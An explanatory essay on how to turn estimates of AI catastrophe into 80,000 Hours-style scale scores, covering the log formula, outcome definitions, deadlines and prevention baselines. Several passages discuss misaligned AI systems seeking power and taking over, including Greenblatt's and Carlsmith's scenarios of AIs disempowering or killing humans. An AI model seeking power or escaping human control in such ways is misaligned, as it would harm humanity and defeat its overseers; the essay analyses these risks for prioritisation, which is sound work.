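# Choosing which probability of AI catastrophe to use in scale estimates

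## What a scale score is and how a probability enters it

People who want their work or donations to do as much good as possible have to choose among problems such as malaria, factory farming, pandemics, climate change and the risks of advanced AI. Since the early 2010s, a small community of researchers and funders has used a rough formula to help them choose. It rates each problem on how large it is, how few people already work on it, and how much progress extra effort would bring. The best-known user is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes a ranked list of world problems. It calls the first rating "scale", meaning how much better the world would be if people solved the problem.

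The scale of malaria is measured mostly by counting deaths and years of ill health. For AI, the harm at issue is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. There is little to count because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the size of the problem enters the formula as a probability. Estimates of that probability vary widely. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a group of researchers to review his report on the subject, and their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

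Two careful analysts can therefore follow the same instructions, agree about everything else, and still give AI very different scale scores. One puts the probability at 10% and gives AI a 16, while the other puts it at 0.1% and gives AI a 12. According to the rule of thumb in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a gap of four or more points between two problems justifies reasonable confidence about which is better to work on, while a gap of three or fewer is a close call. Here, disagreement about one input produces a four-point gap between two scores for the same problem.

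### Three factors that multiply

Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours published its own presentation of that version in 2016, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts. (The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is another name for scale, and tractability for solvability.)

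What the analyst wants to know is how much good one more unit of resources would do, where a unit might be a year of someone's work or a dollar. That is hard to estimate in one go, so 80,000 Hours breaks it into pieces:

good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra unit)

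The first bracket is scale, the second is solvability, and the third is neglectedness. The factors are defined this way so that the middle terms cancel and the product equals good done per unit for any problem.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, express the same split in calculus. If W is the work already going into a problem, neglectedness is 1/W, because one extra worker is a large proportional increase when W is small. They add that the split is most intuitive when returns diminish, especially when they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. With linear returns, the hundredth worker achieves as much as the first, so crowding is no reason to avoid a problem.

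Suppose a problem carries a 10% risk of extinction, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling that workforce would solve a tenth of the problem. The 1,000 additional people would then reduce the risk by one percentage point in total, or 0.001 percentage points each on average.

Problems differ so much on each factor that raw numbers are awkward to handle, so 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale on which a two-point increase represents a factor of ten. Because log(AB) = log(A) + log(B), the analyst can add scores instead of multiplying the underlying quantities. The made-up problem scores 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 6 for solvability, for a total of 28. In the framework's conversion table, 28 corresponds to one extra person reducing existential risk by 0.001%, which matches the result of multiplying the quantities directly. 80,000 Hours advises using the totals only to compare problems,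 because the absolute figures are extremely approximate.

Because the scores are added, any error in the scale score also changes the total by the same number of points. The neglectedness score can be wrong too, but for AI the possible error is much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people researching AI alignment and control at around 1,000, and its *Our list of the most pressing world problems* puts the number working to reduce AI risks of all kinds at under 10,000. Those figures are two points apart on the headcount column of the rubric. 80,000 Hours describes solvability as typically the hardest of the three to score, but published estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by several factors of ten.

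### From a probability to a score

To score scale, 80,000 Hours offers a rubric with several yardsticks side by side, among them world economic output, the incomes of the poorest two billion people, years of healthy life, and the risk of extinction. The analyst finds the column in which solving the problem would do the most and reads off the row. For AI that column is extinction risk. The upper part of the rubric looks like this, with the health column alongside for comparison:

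| Scale score | Reduction in extinction risk if the problem is solved | Years of healthy life saved each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | (blank) |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million |

The pattern continues down to a score of 0, for a reduction of one in a billion.

The rubric gives only whole rows, but a formula that fits them all takes two steps. Every tenfold change in the probability p moves the score S by two points, so S must have the form a + 2 log₁₀(p), with a still to find. The top row says that p = 0.1 scores 16. Since log₁₀(0.1) is −1, that gives 16 = a − 2, and a = 18. So:

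S = 18 + 2 log₁₀(p)

The formula takes p as a fraction, so a probability of 1% is entered as 0.01 and gives a score of 14, matching the rubric. The constant 18 is the score for a catastrophe that is certain to happen without a solution. It is above the rubric's top row, so scoring any probability over 10% requires extending the scale beyond what 80,000 Hours printed.

For example, p could be 5%, the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 that Carlsmith first reached in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) before raising it to above 10%. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −1.3, twice that is −2.6, and the score is 15.4.

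For most purposes the difference between two scores matters more than either score. Subtract one from the other and the 18 drops out:

S₂ − S₁ = 2 log₁₀(p₂ ÷ p₁)

The difference in score between two probabilities depends only on their ratio. Doubling p adds 0.6 points, whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. Adding a full point requires multiplying p by about 3.2, and adding four points, the gap that 80,000 Hours treats as meaningful, requires multiplying it by 100. Whether the risk is 10% or 20% therefore barely affects the score, but whether it is 1% or 0.001% could decide the ranking, even though most people would consider both numbers small.

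### What the formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that solving the problem would reduce the probability of catastrophe from p to zero, and that a catastrophe would destroy all of the future's expected value. Let V be the value of the future if no AI catastrophe occurs, and suppose the future is worth nothing if one does. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p)V. Solving the problem completely would raise it to V, a gain of pV, or p as a share of V.

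The word "completely" means that the formula counts all of p, as if a solution would take the risk to zero. This is legitimate because scale measures the value of solving the entire problem, while solvability covers how much of it anyone can solve. The formula doesn't specify whether p should already allow for the prevention that people will attempt anyway, which is a choice of baseline.

The assumption about the future is more contestable. 80,000 Hours defends it by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but far worse if everyone who might have lived later counts too. A reader who rejects the weight on later generations can still value a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk at about 80 million lives, 1% of the people alive today, but then has no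 reason to accept the rubric's exchange rate between extinction risk and health. A milder objection is that humanity might survive an AI takeover with, say, half the value of its future intact, in which case preventing the takeover would gain half of pV.

Avoiding an AI catastrophe is also worth much less than V if other dangers are likely to end civilisation soon afterwards. A commenter raised this in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, and the organisation's website director replied that such arguments probably do rule out "astronomical" value for reducing existential risk, but still leave it very valuable. All of these objections lower the constant 18, but they don't change the 2 log₁₀(p₂ ÷ p₁) term, provided the analyst makes the same assumption on both sides of the comparison. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing two probabilities of the same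 outcome than for comparing AI with malaria.

Many people would spread their belief over a range of values for p. Since the gain pV is proportional to p, the right number to enter is the mean of that distribution. For the total score, this holds only if the three factors are independent. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with two puzzles, one that pays $1,000 and is practically impossible to solve in an hour, and one that pays $1 and is trivially easy. A coin flip decides which one you get. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, and multiplying these gives $250 for an hour's attempt. The true expected value is under a dollar, because the large prize comes only with the practically impossible puzzle. Something similar could easily be true of AI, since people who think catastrophe is likely often think so because controlling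 advanced AI looks very hard. In that case, a higher scale score should come with a lower solvability score.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems now

80,000 Hours says its choice of yardsticks is "not fully up-to-date" with its latest thinking, though it stands by the broad ideas. It has also stopped publishing scores for its rankings. Its website director explained that the rough calculations behind the scores didn't determine the organisation's views, and that the scores looked more precise than they were. The director now decides the rankings by judgement, starting from the previous list and drawing on surveys of staff and outside advisers.

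In 2026, 80,000 Hours ranks problems without giving them numerical scores. It calls the ranking a "best guess" and is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in at least some ways. Its career guide describes the top three problems as nearly tied: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Its profile on power-seeking AI gives no scale score either. There, 80,000 Hours reports a range of estimates, says it is very uncertain, and adds that even a 1% chance of something like extinction would be worth taking very seriously.

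A score calculated from the formula is therefore the analyst's own, not 80,000 Hours' current verdict. The published rubric is still useful because it converts a disagreement about risk into a definite number of points. But the analyst has to use the same definition of the problem throughout. Until recently, the 80,000 Hours profile on "risks from artificial intelligence" dealt mainly with misaligned systems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added a separate entry for people who use AI to seize power. A probability that covers both dangers should be paired with a count of everyone who works on either. Pairing it with only the handful of people working on power grabs makes the total score too high.

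### Some terms from probability

Estimates of AI risk come in several forms, and a few distinctions prevent most of the mistakes in comparing them.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. Odds and probability are nearly the same for small risks but differ widely for large ones. Going from 90% to 99% raises the probability by a tenth but multiplies the odds by eleven, from 9 to 99. The score formula takes probabilities, so anyone who has averaged odds has to convert the result back to a probability first.

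The mean of a set of answers is their sum divided by the number of answers, and the median is the middle answer when they are listed in order. Suppose five people say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The median is 5%. The mean is about 15%, and most of it comes from the person who said 60%. The mean is about three times the median, a difference of almost one point in the scale score.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true, while an unconditional probability assumes no such condition. Carlsmith's 5% is unconditional, but he calculated it from the probabilities of six premises: that building powerful, agentic AI systems becomes feasible by 2070; that there are strong incentives to build them; that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some misaligned systems seek power over people; that this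 grows into the disempowerment of all of humanity; and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. He multiplied the chance of the first premise by the chance of each later premise given all the earlier ones. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith on every premise will therefore give a number higher than 5% if they quote the chance of catastrophe given that the first premise holds.

The law of total probability connects the two kinds. Write D for the disaster and B for the arrival of advanced AI by some date:

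P(D) = P(D given B) × P(B) + P(D given not B) × P(not B)

The unconditional probability is the sum of the risks in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. If a forecaster sees a 10% risk if advanced AI arrives by 2070, an even chance that it does, and no risk before then if it doesn't, the unconditional estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or 5%. Entering the 10% by mistake would add 0.6 points to the score. The second term is zero only because of how the forecaster set up the question. If B meant the arrival of power-seeking systems in particular, "not B" would include worlds in which people use obedient AI to build weapons, and the sum would have to include the risk in those worlds too.

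## Fixing the outcome and the date before comparing estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030, the median was 0.08%, assuming slow AI progress. The score formula gives results 5.8 points apart for these two numbers, although both come from the same survey.

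Published estimates differ partly because people answer different questions. Readers then compare the answers as if the question had been the same.

### The outcomes people forecast

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in common use, but it has more than one definition. The organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 counted a human population below 5,000 as extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a stricter definition, under which an AI takeover must cause every human to die within 300 years.

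A broader category adds permanent disempowerment, in which people are still alive but have permanently lost control of their future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%. That figure covers both outcomes, although headlines often report it as the risk of extinction alone. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the 5% is extinction, but that there is some evidence the fraction is low, because some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster.

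The same researchers also assumed that AI able to outperform people at every task would exist one day, and divided 100% among long-run results from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad result was again 5%. A broader outcome doesn't always get a higher estimate, however. The mean was 9% for an extremely bad result and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though the first seems to include the second and so should be at least as likely.

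Forecasting studies often use a death toll instead, because a later judge can check it. The Forecasting Research Institute defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This category only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe. Humanity could lose that many people and recover within a century, and it could also lose control to AI systems that kill very few people.

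Some definitions of catastrophe set a far lower bar. In the MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted harm by 2030 as "catastrophic" if it meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, that a worldwide authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths, and that an expert may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Financial loss is probably the easiest, and $100 billion is a fairly low threshold for a catastrophe, given that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 alone.

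### Turning an outcome into a score

The scale score measures the share of the future's value that people can expect to lose, because the extinction column in the 80,000 Hours rubric also allows for an "increase in the expected value of the future". None of these outcomes matches that exactly. Extinction counts in full if nothing of value comes after it, and any other outcome counts in proportion to the value it destroys.

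Suppose an analyst lists several outcomes that don't overlap. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and dᵢ the share of the future's value that it would destroy. Then the expected loss is:

L = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

and the score is S = 18 + 2 log₁₀(L). The formula with a single p is the special case in which one outcome destroys everything. The outcomes must not overlap, or the analyst counts the same loss twice, for example by adding a probability of extinction to a probability of "extinction or disempowerment".

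The 62% chance of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage shows why d matters. Entered directly, it would score 17.6, more than the rubric gives for eliminating a 10% risk of extinction. If, say, one such event in a thousand led to the loss of the whole future, the expected loss would be 0.062% and the score 11.6. The one in a thousand is made up, and it's hard to see how anyone could estimate it precisely. But skipping this step assumes that every such event would lead to the loss of the whole future, which is certainly wrong.

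### Takeover with survivors

For AI, the most important conversion is between takeover and extinction. Redwood Research defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than trades with people that the AIs mostly honour. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, guesses in his notes that about 25% of takeovers would lead to extinction and that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive in expectation.

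Greenblatt starts from the worst case, in which AIs have all the power and no reason to keep people alive. Such AIs would probably kill everyone, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a slight preference for human survival could be enough, whether it came from training or from a bargain with some other party that cares. Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that such a preference exists and is sufficient, then adds the deaths from the struggle for power and from AIs that actively want to kill. A commenter on the notes accepts the same framework but gives only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little, which would make extinction the usual result of a takeover.

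Suppose, for illustration, that takeover has a probability of 20%. With Greenblatt's 25%, the chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, and the chance of a takeover with survivors is the remaining 15%. Extinction alone scores 15.4. The score for both outcomes depends on how much of the future's value is lost when people survive under AI rule:

| Share of value lost if people survive | Expected loss | Scale score | Points above extinction alone |
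|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 15.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 18.5% | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 20% | 16.6 | 1.2 |

Greenblatt gives no percentage for this loss, saying only that the future would probably be "much less good". If survivors kept a billionth of the available resources and the AIs did nothing worthwhile with the rest, the loss would be very close to 100%. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows for a smaller loss, because it treats the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate premise open to doubt. Someone optimistic about the world that misaligned AIs would build should put the loss lower and, to be consistent, should also count human extinction as less than a total loss, since the AIs would still be there to build that world.

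The percentages also depend on what the analyst compares the AI-run future with. Carlsmith discusses measuring humanity's potential by the best future open to it, whereas the scale score uses the expected value of the future if AI causes no catastrophe. Suppose that expected value is half the value of the best possible future, and a future under AI rule would be worth a tenth of the best. Takeover then destroys 80% of the expected value, so d is 80%. Comparing the AI-run future with the best possible one would instead give 90%.

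Greenblatt thinks it makes little practical difference whether extinction follows 10% of takeovers or 90%. The formula supports this if the analyst scores takeover as a whole. With a 20% chance of takeover and a 90% loss for survivors, raising the extinction figure from 10% to 90% changes the score by less than 0.1 points. If the analyst scores only extinction, the same change moves the score by 1.9 points.

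### A dispute over one definition

These issues came up in public over an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree about a question work on it together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had asked forecasters for the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. The term covered extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

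Greenblatt objected to the study's definition in the comments on the forum post that announced the results, Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues' *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He expected AI takeover to come with a booming economy and some surviving humans, so the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from takeover. In one of his examples of what it missed, AIs kill billions of people in a violent takeover and then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. In another, AIs gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything. That case would not count as takeover under Redwood Research's definition, so even one person's estimates can need converting. A permanent dictatorship run by people with AI would also fall outside the study's definition, because it needn't shrink the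 economy or the population.

The researchers replied that they had wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing experts, they couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Their more worried advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered. The researchers welcomed one of Greenblatt's suggestions for a future test, which was to check whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to.

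Forecasters need to know what will count as a catastrophe, but an analyst needs the probability of an event that destroys value, and such an event may be hard to define precisely. A factor of four is worth 1.2 points, so the difference in definition matters, but it can't account for most of the disagreement in the study. The worried group's median for existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%, a gap of 4.4 points. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, still 3 points apart.

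Greenblatt's conversion factor is also one person's view, and other forecasters may not share it. Applying it to the worried group's 20% would give 80%, which nobody in that exchange proposed. It's better to ask each forecaster about each outcome, or at least to say whose conversion factor was used.

Even when a question names disempowerment, people may interpret the term differently. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another thought extinction was fairly hard to bring about and disempowerment was hard to define. A third took disempowerment to mean a future that keeps few or none of our values, which would make it nearly a total loss.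 Respondents may therefore expect the same events but give different percentages, or give the same percentage but expect very different losses.

### Converting between dates

A person's probability of a catastrophe by 2050 can't be larger than their probability of the same catastrophe by 2100, which can't be larger than their probability that it ever happens. How much larger the later numbers should be depends on how the risk is spread over time.

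The simplest method assumes a constant yearly rate. If the probability is p₁ over T₁ years, then over T₂ years it is:

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(T₂ ÷ T₁)

Assuming a constant risk over time suits hazards like asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one century as the next, but it's a poor fit for a danger that comes mainly from one technological transition. A patient who faces a 5% risk of dying in an operation doesn't face another 5% every year afterwards. Similarly, if people build AI that can take over the world, and keep it under control, much of the danger may have passed.

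A better starting point is to multiply the chance that the transition has happened by a given date by the risk if it happens. Suppose there's a 50% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives by 2050, 80% by 2100 and 95% ever, and a 10% risk of catastrophe soon after it arrives. The two methods agree for 2050 and then separate:

| Deadline | Risk from one transition | Constant yearly rate, starting from the 2050 figure |
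|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 5% | 5% |
| 2100 | 8% | about 15% |
| Ever | 9.5% | 100% |

Changing the date from 2050 to "ever" adds 0.6 points to the score with a single transition, but 2.6 points with a constant rate, because catastrophe then becomes certain eventually. The single-transition method assumes the same 10% risk whenever AI arrives. Forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel argued that faster progress is riskier because society has less time to adapt. If so, late arrivals should add less to the score than this method implies.

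The panel's own answers don't follow a constant rate. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That works out at roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. With slow progress the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%, so the yearly risk rises from about 0.02% before 2030 to 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, then falls back to 0.02%. Extending the 2030 figure at a constant rate would overshoot the panel's answer for 2100 in the rapid case, at about 15%, and undershoot it in the slow case, at 1.3%. (Each figure is a separate median, so the series may not match any one expert's view.)

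AI researchers in the 2023 survey also seem to have had something like a single transition in mind. One randomly chosen group estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment with no time limit, and another estimated it for the next 100 years. The median was 5% in both groups. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, respectively, a difference of 1.8 points that could easily be chance. Converting these respondents' 100-year estimates to estimates with no time limit therefore changes them very little.

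The choice of deadline matters a lot for people who expect the transition to come late. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. A deadline of 2100 therefore leaves out most of the period in which the sceptics expect AI to become dominant. They put existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, but gave a 30% chance to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The difference reflects the broader outcomes as well as the later date.

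In principle, the scale score should use the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, because a catastrophe in 2150 would destroy nearly as much of a long future as one in 2050. But other people will have centuries to work on a danger that is centuries away. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to account for this future effort, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now. An analyst who includes the risk of a catastrophe in 2450 in the scale score but counts only today's researchers in the neglectedness score will make the problem look more urgent than it is.

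Some estimates don't use calendar dates. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as giving a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 22% chance of AI takeover. Comparing the 20% with a forecast for 2100 requires multiplying it by the chance that people build such AI by about 2090, then adding any risk by 2100 from cases where they build it later or never.

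### A checklist for headline estimates

Before putting a published percentage into the formula, or setting it beside another one, a reader can check these points:

1. What would count as the event? The exact wording matters, especially anything after an "or", because the easiest condition to meet may account for most of the probability.
2. How much of the future's value would the event destroy? If the answer is less than all of it, multiply the probability by that share.
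3. Which bad futures does the definition leave out? A death toll misses a takeover that spares most people, and a figure for takeover by misaligned AI misses people who use AI to seize power.
4. What is the deadline, and does the clock start now or when someone builds a certain kind of AI?
5. Does the number depend on a condition, such as rapid progress or the arrival of advanced AI? If so, convert it to an unconditional probability first.
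6. Whose judgement supplied each conversion? A forecaster's own figures for extinction and takeover are safer than a ratio borrowed from somebody else.

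## Choosing a baseline, with or without further prevention

Michael Aird's 2020 database of existential-risk estimates lists two figures from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah for the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe. One, about 10%, assumes no additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect future generations. The other, about 5%, allows for the work Shah expected longtermists to do.

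The 10% is a no-intervention baseline, the probability of the outcome if people make no further effort of a stated kind to prevent it. The 5% is an unconditional estimate, which takes into account the efforts people will probably make. Either can go into a scale score, but the choice affects how the analyst has to score solvability and neglectedness.

### What "no intervention" leaves in place

Shah gave his number in an August 2019 interview, which appears in full in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). The interviewer, Asya Bergal, asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". Shah said 80 to 90%, then leaned towards 90%. The published summary changed the condition to no additional intervention "from current longtermists", and the bad outcome to human extinction caused by AI "adversarially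 optimizing against humans". Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019) shortened this to a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention".

A commenter on the forum version of *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* pointed out that these are different claims. Shah replied that the wording about longtermists was the best. He added that nobody should take the number too seriously, because he might have said 80% or 95% at another time of day.

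That wording leaves a lot of prevention in place. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually and to fail in small ways before it could fail in large ones. He also expected developers to fix the underlying faults, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. (In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, when he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, he still expected people to see problems coming.) The risk would be far higher if developers had no chance to make those corrections. Shah guessed a 70% chance of doom if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, though he trusted that number even less than the others.

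Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) uses the unconditional baseline. Ord gives unaligned AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and writes that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". He also considered assuming business as usual, in which concern about the risks and the resources devoted to them stay at today's levels. His numbers would then have been "substantially higher", but he thought they would have overstated the chance of a catastrophe. For all existential risks combined, he puts the risk at 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 all things considered.

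If the same halving applies to AI, Ord's 10% corresponds to 20% under business as usual. This is easy to confuse with a different 20% that Ord uses. Aird quotes Ord explaining the 10% as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. That 20% is conditional on the technology arriving, not on people ceasing to try to prevent the catastrophe.

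A more recent version comes from Saeri and colleagues, whose study appears at the end of this section. They asked experts to picture companies and governments carrying on as they do now, with no "additional AI-specific risk mitigations". The three versions rule out different things:

| What the baseline rules out | What continues | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Further work by longtermists | Safety work by developers, governments and everyone else | Shah's 10% |
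| New AI-specific mitigations by anyone | Existing practices | The business-as-usual scenario of Saeri and colleagues |
| Any growth in concern or resources | Effort at today's level | The business-as-usual assumption that Ord rejected |

The last two sound alike but differ in how they treat new safety techniques, which a fixed number of researchers could still invent. Developers could adopt such a technique under Ord's version, but not under the study's wording if taken literally.

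The first version has become harder to apply since 2019. Shah now leads a safety team inside a large company, and it isn't obvious whether that team would still exist without further longtermist work. One could call the team's work longtermist because some of its members have longtermist motives, or ordinary corporate caution because the company pays for it. The word "additional" is also ambiguous. Aird wasn't sure whether Shah meant no more intervention from then on or none at all, and only the first includes the benefit of work longtermists had already done.

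### How far the baseline moves the score

Let p₀ be the risk without further effort, and f the fraction of that risk that people's expected efforts will remove. The unconditional risk is then:

p = p₀(1 − f)

Taking p₀ = 20% and f = 50%, the unconditional risk is 10%. The two scores are 16.6 and 16.0. In general the gap between them is:

S₀ − S = −2 log₁₀(1 − f)

The gap doesn't depend on p₀, so it can be worked out once for any f:

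| Fraction of the risk that expected efforts remove | Unconditional risk if p₀ is 20% | Gap in scale score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 68% | 6.4% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 4.0 |

Shah's original two numbers imply that f is 50%. By Aird's reading, Shah became more worried in 2020 and moved to about 15% without longtermist intervention and 9% with it, which makes f 40% and the gap 0.4 points. The uncertainty in the numbers is larger, at 1.2 points, because Shah remarked that he might have said 80% or 95%, which implies a risk anywhere from 5% to 20%.

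So the choice of baseline matters fairly little for estimates like Ord's and Shah's. It could matter a lot for somebody who expects AI to go well because developers will solve the problem. Suppose an optimist thinks that powerful AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody tried to prevent it, but that companies and governments will remove 99% of that risk. The unconditional estimate is 0.5%, for a score of 13.4, and the estimate with no prevention by anyone is 50%, for a score of 17.4. The optimist could agree with a pessimist about how dangerous the technology is and disagree only about how people will respond. But if the baseline excluded only longtermists' work, the optimist might give almost the same number for both estimates, because they expect other people to do nearly all of the prevention.

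### Which baseline answers which question

Someone choosing a career wants to know what one more person can prevent. That person can only prevent a catastrophe that would happen despite everyone else's efforts, and the unconditional estimate is the probability of such a catastrophe. With a p₀ of 20% and an f of 50%, other people will remove ten percentage points of risk, so a newcomer can only reduce the remaining ten.

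Shah's guesses show how much the effect of all longtermist work can differ from the effect of additional work. He expected longtermists to reduce the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, a cut of five percentage points, though he called the 1 in 20 "very made up". If they put in surprisingly more effort than that, he guessed the risk would fall to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, a further cut of 1 to 1.7 points. He expected diminishing returns, mostly because a lot of extra effort was already coming. Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in his 2019 guesses, which are also in Aird's database. He thought that failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Doing one portion of safety work really well might recover five percentage points, while one additional person might easily contribute about 1 part in 20,000, or 0.005 points.

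There's also a practical argument for the unconditional figure. According to Shah, Ord thinks it's clearer not to condition on anything, because it's usually unclear what the condition is. Shah's own 90%, for example, has been worded in several ways. Unconditional forecasts can also be checked against events, at least for outcomes short of extinction. Nobody will ever observe a world in which people made no further effort at prevention, so a forecast about that world can't be checked.

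The no-intervention figure is more useful to a foundation that wants to know what a whole field is worth. The field's expected work removes p₀ − p, or p₀f, which can't be calculated from the unconditional estimate alone. Suppose p₀ is 20% and the field is on course to remove 99% of it. The field as a whole is then preventing 19.8 percentage points of risk, leaving an unconditional risk of 0.2% and a scale score of 12.6. That low score may be a reason to spend the next dollar elsewhere, but if every funder left because of it, most of the prevented risk would come back.

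I don't expect one number to serve both purposes. The 80,000 Hours framework measures the good that one extra unit of resources does, so the unconditional estimate is the natural default for a scale score. The choice is harder for an organisation that advises thousands of people, because a forecaster may already have counted the people the organisation will recruit. To measure its own effect, it would need an estimate of the risk given everyone's efforts except those it causes.

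### Counting the same prevention twice

The no-intervention figure can still produce a correct total if the analyst measures solvability against the same problem. The 80,000 Hours framework makes this easy to get wrong because it describes the problem in two ways. It defines solvability as the fraction of the "remaining problem" that doubling direct effort would solve, but the heading of its scoring table refers to the problem "defined in Scale". These are the same problem if the scale score uses the unconditional risk, but not if it uses the no-intervention risk.

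Shah estimates the risk at 10% without longtermist effort, 5% with the effort he expects, and 4% with "surprisingly much" effort. He didn't specify how much that is, but if it means double the expected effort, the doubling reduces the risk by one percentage point. That is a fifth of the 5% that would otherwise remain, or a tenth of the original 10%.

| Risk used for scale | Fraction used for solvability | Implied cut in risk | Scale + solvability |
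|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (unconditional) | 20% of what remains | 1 point | 15.4 + 6.6 = 22.0 |
| 10% (no intervention) | 10% of the original | 1 point | 16.0 + 6.0 = 22.0 |
| 10% (no intervention) | 20% of what remains | 2 points | 16.0 + 6.6 = 22.6 |

The last row is wrong because it credits the extra workers with removing a fifth of the full risk, when other people were already going to remove half of it. This error always inflates the total by −2 log₁₀(1 − f), which is also the gap between the two baselines. That is 0.6 points here, and would be two points if expected efforts removed 90% of the risk. The opposite mistake, pairing the unconditional 5% with a tenth of the original problem, makes the total too low by the same amount.

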